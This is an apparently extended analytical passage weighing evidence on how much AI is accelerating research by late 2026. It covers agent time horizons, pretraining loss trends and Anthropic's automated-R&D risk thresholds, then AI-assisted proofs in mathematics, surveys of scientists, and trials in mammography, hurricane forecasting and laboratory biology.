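Naam concludes from data like these that forecasters have mistaken progress on tidy test problems for progress on research. At a success rate of 80%, the time horizon on real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capability index and METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates predict.

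Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times a capable person who is new to the project, while a company's own expert might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this, but a three- or fourfold gap remains after accounting for it.

The choice of 80% explains much of the slow growth. When an S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses is fitted to the table's two figures for each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about two and a quarter hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, within the range for METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 or 17. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, particularly at the 80% end, but the pattern would reconcile Naam's finding with the rapid rise in the table. Agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable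 at short ones. Narayanan's team found something similar when it measured reliability separately from accuracy.

The success rates may also understate the improvement. Researchers have given agents more complex work as the agents have improved, so the four-hour tasks in October were probably harder than those in March.

The relevant time horizon depends on how people use the agents. Nobody can leave an agent unsupervised for a week if it fails a fifth of its 16-minute tasks. But an agent that completes half of its two-hour tasks can still save a lot of time for a researcher who checks the results, because a failure often wastes only the time it takes to notice it. Naam's figures are therefore strong evidence that people still direct the research, but much weaker evidence that it hasn't sped up.

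Naam's worry about benchmarks does apply to METR's figure of 1.9, since the AECI covers well-specified tasks that a computer or a marking scheme can grade. METR gives this as a reason the figure could be too high, but adds that the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. The tests are also becoming less informative, because the best models now score close to the maximum on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. METR's own tests of public models have a similar problem, as the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) indicates: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

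### Faster progress in pretraining

Pretraining loss is a measure of AI progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of this loss over several years, measured on its own computer code. METR calculated from the record, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

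This is surprising because loss normally falls more and more slowly. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the avoidable loss, the part that better training could still remove, by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 20 and the avoidable loss starts at 1, three tenfold increases reduce it by 0.20, then 0.16, then 0.13. A company that increases its computing power at a steady rate should therefore see its loss fall more slowly over time, but the decline at OpenAI accelerated sharply.

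The record partly supports METR's assessment of Anthropic, since it shows an acceleration at a different company on a different kind of measure. But it doesn't show that AI was the cause, because better data or a single good idea from a human researcher could also lower the loss. And loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that models become useful seven times as fast. OpenAI treats the big effect of AI as still to come, writing that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

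Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, urged caution about this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), arguing that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also wrote that better algorithms, more than added computing power, have driven the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates have typically been too high.

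If Kaplan is right, faster research has a larger effect on AI progress than it does in many models. If software research accounts for 80% of recent progress, rather than the half that Forethought assumed, tripling its speed would make overall progress 2.6 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to discover better algorithms. It therefore remains disputed whether experiments are a bottleneck.

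### Whether the gain is still modest

Anthropic's warning threshold for AI-driven research is a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and by its own estimate the company has come very close. In August, it said in the public version of a risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

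METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that, on her reading of the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

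The estimates are too uncertain for it to matter much whether the best figure is slightly above or below two. Anthropic's overall pace is no longer modest by the standard of claim B, at least on well-specified tasks. AI's own contribution is harder to classify, since it could be as low as 1.3, using the trend for all developers, or about 1.7, using METR's main estimates, both short of a doubling. Supporters of the modest-gains view can reasonably say that AI has not yet doubled the pace of research anywhere that outsiders can check. They can no longer reasonably say that AI makes hardly any difference, as they could in early 2025.

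The claim that people direct the research has held up better, especially for the most important decisions. But it now describes late 2026 rather than a lasting limit of AI. AI-led work at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress within the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. The index may provide a better test. If Anthropic was mainly catching up with OpenAI, its scores should keep rising by about 29 points a year, or more slowly. If AI is increasingly driving the research, the scores should start rising faster again in 2027, when Anthropic will no longer have anyone to catch up with.

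## Mathematics before and after the AI proofs of 2026

Outsiders have to take on trust much of what AI companies report about their own research, but anyone with enough computing power can check a formal proof. Mathematics is therefore the best place to see what research AI can do. It is also where forecasters made some of their largest errors.

### What people expected

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. According to Todd, AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of that level.

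LEAP's panel expected it sooner. In *Wave 2* (2025), which closed in September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially assisting in solving one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with the top quarter of experts giving at least 50% and the bottom quarter no more than 10%.

Optimists pointed out that proofs can be verified and that AI was improving quickly on competition problems. Pessimists replied that an olympiad problem takes a gifted teenager an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career and probably needs new concepts. Some answers were low mainly because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so several panelists thought the early dates were almost impossible whatever AI could do.

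Forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark were also too low. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted that the best AI score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

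There was good evidence for such a gap at the time. In 2025 a team of mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). A team member said an expert could have found any single result in a few months. As late as February 2026, the Fields medalist Martin Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The blog Computational Complexity (2026), which quoted Hairer, compared AI to an early graduate student but warned that this could change quickly.

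### From May to November 2026

It changed within months.

| Date | Result | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry | Internal OpenAI model |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions | Claude Fable |
| August | Solutions to ten major open problems | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra |
| September 8 | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
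| October 5 | Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths | Internal Claude model |
| October 6 | 722 manuscripts on open problems | Internal OpenAI model |
| November 20 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with Levent Alpöge |

The first three results come from Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a counterexample, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

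People steered this search more than the phrase "10,000 agents" suggests. OpenAI staff launched it after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. When the agents solved a related problem, staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes. Later, staff had another AI system pass the best ideas between groups. The proof took 88 hours and the computer check another 17. The proof also relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already built flows that break down, but only by using an outside force that wasn't smooth. The AI found a way to keep the force smooth, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

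The AI needed far less human guidance for OpenAI's October release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company told Scientific American nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, said people should treat that description as unverified until others can use the model. His doubt is about how the AI found the proofs, which a reader can't reconstruct from the proofs alone.

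thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, cites a count by the site Proof of Atlas that the release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which means that probably no fast method can do it.

Even after September, people expected the next Millennium problem to take longer. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If both this forecast and LEAP's earlier 10% forecast were right, the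 chance of two solutions in 2026 was at most about 1%.

### How two of the proofs came about

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Finding the shortest route between every pair of n places on a map takes about n³ steps. After decades without substantial improvement, computer scientists adopted the working hypotheses that these exponents could not be lowered, and proved that many other problems are hard if the hypotheses are true.

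Nobody set out to refute the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. An Anthropic employee was using an internal Claude model to study open problems in cryptography and told it to verify and improve some constructions that depended on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a fast algorithm for the related problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports that Claude produced 16 million tokens (word fragments) of output without any human input.

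The algorithm concerns a large N × N table in which each entry is the sum of D products. Only about N²/√D of the entries matter. Computing these one at a time takes N²√D steps, and computing the whole table takes a little over N². Claude started from a method for whole tables that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and dropped the operations needed only for unwanted entries. That reduces the work to about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than it would take to write the table down. Other researchers had built reductions to show that problems were hard, and those reductions turn this algorithm into faster methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems.

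Anthropic gave the algorithm to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in September, under a confidentiality agreement. They had tried similar ideas before, starting from other formulas, and failed. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, replaced one of Claude's steps with known results, derived further consequences and wrote the paper. An Anthropic model then checked the main results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step.

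Other people built on the paper within weeks. Nine days after it appeared, Karingula and Lovett (2026) used AI agents, under their direction, to develop the simpler argument with weaker exponents given in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, found a different algorithm and extended it to any odd number of summands.

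The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths. These results overturn assumptions in their field but probably won't save anyone money. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the number of steps by less than 2%, and the extra work in each step would probably cancel even that.

The second proof began in the summer, when an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture, from 1859, is that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. If true, it would allow the tightest possible estimates of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Claude failed, but according to Anthropic, it raised the share of these zeros that provably lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

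Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, then worked on the hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks. In the announcement, which thezvi reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guiding the search to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps and "far outpaced" him near the end.

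The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day after its release, members of the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that it is valid and proves the right statement. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks and found no errors, while Alpöge admits to not yet understanding all the arguments. People still have to turn the code into an explanation that others can follow.

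The two cases differ in how much people directed the research. Alpöge chose the question and the approach for the Riemann proof, so a person directed at least the first part of it. In the 3SUM case, a person chose only the general area. Claude worked alone and answered a larger question than the one it was given, and a Claude model later did the formal check. The 3SUM case comes close to failing the "human-directed" half of claim B, although people decided what was worth publishing and made it understandable.

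The publicly available models can also do some of this. In November, Fischer's *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another standard hardness assumption. Fischer described the result as "almost entirely due to AI", obtained in a long chat with minimal human input. A second team independently refuted the same assumption. After the team suggested an approach on October 12, ChatGPT found the main result "with a little encouragement", according to *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026).

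### What young mathematicians think

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) is a survey in which three MIT mathematicians asked graduate students and postdocs how AI was affecting them. They collected 268 responses between September 17 and October 8 from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% of respondents were graduate students, and most respondents worked in pure mathematics.

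Nearly 70% said the probability that they would stay in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Only 9% said it had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, which also gives these results:

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
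| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The written answers explain some of the pessimism. Several respondents feared spending months on a problem only for someone to solve it with a single prompt, and at least one had dropped two projects for that reason. Others had stopped discussing unfinished work. One wrote that partial results are no longer publishable because somebody may soon use AI to settle the whole question. Another got more done with AI and felt much more pessimistic as a result, because they expected it to take over the remaining work within about a year.

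The survey spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. Worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues say the survey is not rigorous data collection and that their own opinions may have influenced the questions. The main question records only the direction of change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to quit. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof, so the mood may well have worsened since.

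Established mathematicians seemed calmer in July, when Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 people at the field's largest conference. Many expected AI to complement their work, but Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected it to become "robustly superhuman" at the job very soon and was leaving to work on safety at OpenAI. Timing partly explains the difference between the interviews and the survey, but a professor with a permanent post also has much less to lose than a student.

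### Disruption in one profession

A survey of intentions can't show that people are leaving mathematics. Claim C would fail for this profession if doctoral applications, hiring or the number of young researchers dropped sharply. Those figures won't be available for a year or more.

Mathematics already meets the other part of the definition, change too fast for institutions to adjust to. Clay's president told the BBC that the rules of the Millennium Prize date from "a pre-AI era", and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge can win it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). After the dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes, an independent group of nine advisers formed at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On September 29 it asked AI companies not to test unreleased models on advanced mathematical problems. A week later OpenAI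 published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, as Qubit's *A matematika történetének legjelentősebb pillanata* (2026) reports. Universities still judge young mathematicians largely by their publications, though a paper is now much weaker evidence of what its author can do.

This can fairly be called disruptive change, but it has had almost no effect on the economy. Few people work as research mathematicians, and even the October results with obvious potential uses have not yet been applied. One of them reduces the number of steps theoretically needed to multiply large tables of numbers, which takes up most of the world's computing, but nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice. National statistics could therefore show little change while one profession after another went through something similar.

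Whether mathematics is advancing faster depends on what mathematics is for. Mathematicians solved one Millennium problem in the first 26 years, and AI helped settle two more within eleven weeks, so the pace of solving famous problems has far more than doubled. But 25 leading mathematicians argued in an open letter in September that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. They warned that a flood of answers could destroy sources of new ideas. Progress in understanding has probably sped up much less, because people still have to read, explain and connect the proofs, and that work has become the bottleneck.

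### Why mathematics moved first

A computer can tell a correct formal proof from an incorrect one. This used to be of little help because experts took so long to translate an ordinary proof into Lean. In August 2026, Claude produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Automatic checking also helps with training, since a model can practice on millions of problems and get reliable feedback on which answers were right.

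Mathematics doesn't need physical experiments either. The Navier–Stokes agents finished in less than four days, while the battery laboratory described earlier would still have had months of charging tests to run.

Attempts also take little computing, and a failed one does no harm. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release and published nothing from most of the attempts. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If an expert had needed a week to judge each attempt, the whole set would have taken one person about 77 years, but a machine check removes most of that work.

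Formal checking doesn't yet remove all the need for human review. Only 162 of the 722 manuscripts came with a Lean check of their main result, and OpenAI warned that others might contain errors. OpenAI soon withdrew three, none of which had a Lean proof. People also have to check that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and no program can decide whether a theorem is interesting.

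### How far mathematics is a guide to other fields

Mathematics may be a special case, since few fields share all these advantages. The ten forecasts that Ajeya Cotra scored in Planned Obsolescence support this, since AI was far ahead of schedule in mathematics but only roughly on schedule in organizing events. Even within mathematics, AI is weaker at the parts that are harder to check. Several people told Cotra that agents could find a proof but couldn't explain it well enough to write the paper. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on fluid equations, called the first AI-generated proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read".

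Checkability can't be the whole explanation, because proofs were just as checkable in 2025, when AlphaEvolve was making small improvements. The models have improved since then. The discovery of the 3SUM algorithm also apparently didn't depend on a formal check, since Anthropic ran that check only after the paper was finished. The model kept a long and original argument correct on its own, and that ability should be useful elsewhere.

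The results also undermine a general argument for modest gains. Skeptics on LEAP's panel doubted that the current kind of AI could produce deep new concepts in any field, and mathematics was their prime example. Some of the new proofs do mostly combine familiar ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said this of OpenAI's October result on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, but that the full proof struck him at first glance as completely different. A limit on AI's creativity is now a poor reason to expect modest gains in chemistry or medicine, and slow experiments and the difficulty of judging results are much better reasons.

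Mathematics is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens once checking and testing become easy, but not to when other fields will speed up. Programming is the closest to mathematics, though tests can show only that software runs as specified, not that anyone needed it. AI research is less similar. A computer can score a new training method automatically, which is why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to help AI improve AI. But each attempt uses scarce computing power, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

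## Laboratory science, medicine and weather forecasting

Unlike mathematicians, most laboratory scientists need materials, equipment and often months of waiting to test an idea. Their fields provide the best support so far for the view that modest AI productivity gains can speed up research without disruptive change, though weather forecasting fits that view less well than biology does.

### Seven hours a week

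Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

If 40 hours of work now takes 33, a scientist can do 40/33, or about 1.2 times as much, in a full week. That labor uplift is far below a doubling, and it may still be too high. People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Scientists also have to check AI's output, and 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the saving on checking. If the seven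 hours don't already account for this, a scientist who spends exactly a quarter of them on checking saves 5.25 hours, and the uplift falls to about 1.15.

The gain in finished research is probably smaller still. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten hypotheses a year and test all ten. If AI helps it come up with twelve but it can still test only ten, it finishes no more research than before, and its backlog grows by two hypotheses a year. This is an example of Amdahl's law, and 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

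A laboratory can pick its best ten ideas from a longer list. But Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey didn't measure how good the untested ideas were. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which would make each test less likely to find anything surprising.

Records of what scientists ask AI to do also suggest that it helps mostly with desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. Over half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing. Yet 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field.

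People in the drug industry are less impressed with AI at the laboratory bench. In a 2026 poll by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences nonprofit, 54% named regulatory paperwork as the area where AI helped most and only 1% named the wet lab, according to R&D World's *New survey shows just 1% report AI’s value in the wet lab*. The published shares add up to less than 100%, so each person probably chose a single area, and those who chose another area may still find AI useful in the wet lab.

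### Three times as many papers

Publication records don't depend on scientists' own estimates, and at first sight they show much larger gains. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find signs of AI methods in the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million natural-science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

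These figures are weak evidence about today's chatbots, because the papers go back to 1980 and "AI" here includes older techniques such as neural networks that classify images. Scientists who have large datasets and good programmers are more likely to use AI, and they might have published more anyway. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

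They also found that AI papers as a group covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. To measure this, they turned each paper into a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then compared how widely batches of papers spread out. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so researchers were concentrating on popular results without building much on each other's work. The likely reason is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data.

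However, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to more novel papers as well as more citations. Both results could be right, since individual papers can combine ideas in new ways while the field concentrates on fewer areas.

### How selection can look like productivity

A study of chatbots found a smaller but still large gain. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They counted a scientist as an AI user from the first abstract that showed statistical signs of AI writing. After that date, output was 36% to 60% higher, depending on the preprint site.

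*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this way of dating AI use can produce such a rise even if AI has no effect. If a detector flagged 30% of papers at random, a scientist would be more likely to get at least one flag in a month when they posted more papers. Months without a flag would therefore tend to be months with few papers, and every month before a scientist's first flag is by definition a month without one.

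The size of the error follows from a simple model. If a scientist posts μ papers in an average month, and the number varies randomly in the usual way for counts (a Poisson distribution), the expected number in the month before the first flag is

μ(1 − p)

where p is the chance that any one paper gets a flag. With p = 0.3, that is 0.7μ. Output in later months is back at μ, so it seems to have risen by a factor of 1/0.7, or 43%, although the scientist's habits never changed.

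Renault and colleagues then tried this on real papers. Output seemed to rise by about 43% when they rebuilt the original analysis with an AI detector, and by about 45% when they replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find". They argue that this method can't distinguish a real effect from a false one, not that AI has no effect on output. The objection is convincing, and the 36% to 60% figure should not count as evidence of a gain.

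Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, avoided the problem by counting all the papers that scientists posted on the preprint site arXiv, without trying to detect AI. From December 2025, soon after companies released agents that could work for long periods, submissions outside computer science ran 17% above their earlier trend. The change differed greatly between fields:

| Field | Growth in papers, January–September 2025 | Growth, January–September 2026 |
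|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% |
| Theoretical particle physics | 4% | 22% |
| Condensed matter physics | 9% | 17% |
| Astrophysics | 12% | 14% |
| Experimental particle physics | 14% | 11% |
| Quantitative biology | 20% | −3% |

Theoretical and experimental particle physics are useful to compare because they share conferences and funding. Growth rose sharply among theorists but slowed among experimenters. However, both branches were about equally far ahead of their earlier trends, so the comparison isn't decisive. Something else may have changed in the desk-based fields at the same time, but Contaldi knows of no good candidate.

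Contaldi's own paper is an example of what AI can do for research that needs only public data. An agent retrieved the records, ran the statistics and wrote a full first draft in under four hours. Contaldi intervened about 60 times and thought the same work would have taken at least a week by hand. An agent could not have done the same for an experiment with live animals.

### Why more papers need not mean more knowledge

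A scientist can double a publication count by splitting one result into two papers, without adding any knowledge. arXiv now limits each person to two new submissions a month, partly because of a rise in thin and fragmented papers. In Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, a neuroscientist blames the reward system. Universities judge researchers by papers and grants because those are easy to count, so researchers have good reason to use AI for more of the safe work that reliably produces both.

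Extra papers also take up other scientists' time. Reviewers have long treated careful, complex writing as a rough sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that this sign still held for papers without signs of AI, but that among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to reach a journal or conference. That finding doesn't depend on the disputed dating method. Reviewers now have more papers to judge and can rely less on the writing to judge them, so review is another likely bottleneck.

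### Reading mammograms

Breast screening is one of the few medical uses of AI that has been tested in a large randomized trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI sorted the mammograms into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and helped the radiologists spot possible cancers.

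In a screening trial, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more cancers being missed and appearing before the next screening. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the standard set in advance, which was that AI should not be substantially worse.

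*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. That corresponds to a labor uplift of 1/0.56, or about 1.8, for this step. The rest of the process takes as long as before. Staff still take the images, at least one radiologist still reads each examination, and doctors still confirm a suspected cancer and treat it. Nobody yet knows whether the extra detections save lives, because the trial didn't measure deaths. It also didn't measure overdiagnosis, the discovery of cancers that would never have caused harm.

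Other screening programs may gain less than the Swedish trial, which found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists two other prospective studies with gains of 14% and 4%, and the 4% gain could be due to chance. The Swedish trial also took almost five years from the first participant to the final results, and AI changed a great deal in that time.

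In less routine medical work, doctors can limit the gains from AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This was one trial with an old model, but it shows that human direction of AI can keep the gains modest.

### Forecasting hurricanes

Weather forecasting has more in common with mathematics than with medicine. AI models can be trained on decades of detailed records, and forecasters can check a forecast against the actual weather within days.

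The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model, published in Nature in August 2026, are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, up to September 6 of the 2026 season, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

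Part of one season is a short test. But conventional weather forecasts used to gain only about one day of range per decade, so an extra day from a new type of model is hard to call modest. AI has improved the calculation in the middle of the forecasting process, and it can take over more of the process. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Aardvark Weather, a system that replaced the entire sequence of conventional calculations. Satellites and aircraft still have to measure the storm first. Human forecasters then decide on the official forecast, local officials decide whether to evacuate, and an evacuation takes as long as it did before.

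### Novices in a biology laboratory

The clearest case of AI making little difference comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks.

AI can help a novice find and understand a laboratory procedure faster. The novice still has to measure tiny volumes accurately, keep samples free of contamination and notice when something looks wrong, and written advice is a poor substitute for practice in these skills.

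However, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Suppose the novices were split evenly, with about 76 in each group, and half of those without AI completed a task. The difference would be statistically significant only if about two-thirds or more of those with AI completed it. The models tested are also now well over a year old, and an experienced biologist, who already has the manual skills, might gain more from the same advice.

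### The materials paper that MIT disowned

For about six months, the best evidence on AI in the laboratory seemed to be a paper that an MIT doctoral student posted in November 2024. It described a large company that had given an AI tool to randomly chosen teams drawn from more than 1,000 materials scientists. The scientists with AI supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes. Other researchers cited the paper widely, and *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), an essay from Google DeepMind, linked to it that same November.

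On May 16, 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the paper should be withdrawn. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), published two weeks earlier, had relied on the study, so it now carries a note about MIT's statement.

The numbers were easy to believe. Optimists saw a large gain in discovery, while skeptics saw it shrink from 44% to 17% by the product stage, as they would expect from a bottleneck. The paper also mentioned an ethics approval and acknowledged guidance from leading economists, but none of this showed that the data were real.

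Given MIT's statement, the 44% figure is no evidence that AI helps materials scientists or that it doesn't, and anything published before May 2025 about AI and scientific productivity may partly rest on it. Evidence for modest gains needs the same caution. Someone who believes in bottlenecks would expect a growing backlog of hypotheses, which is a reason to remember that the backlog figure comes from people recruited online who described their own work.

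### Automated laboratories and better models

Experiments may become faster, since companies are trying to automate them too. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes two examples from 2026. Ginkgo Bioworks lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language, get a price immediately and have the company's robots carry it out. Parallel Bio is building a laboratory where robots handle liquids and collect data around the clock while biologists design the experiments.

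A robot running around the clock works 168 hours a week instead of 40, or 4.2 times as long. That would clear a backlog quickly if the delay came from having too few staff. It helps much less when the experiment itself is slow. Ten more rigs would let the battery laboratory described earlier test many more cells at once, but each cell would still need six months of charging and discharging. If the next design depends on the results, the project still has to wait.

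Current robots also can't do most experiments. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation works mostly for some kinds of chemistry and is much harder with animals. Automated laboratories can be too expensive for most scientists.

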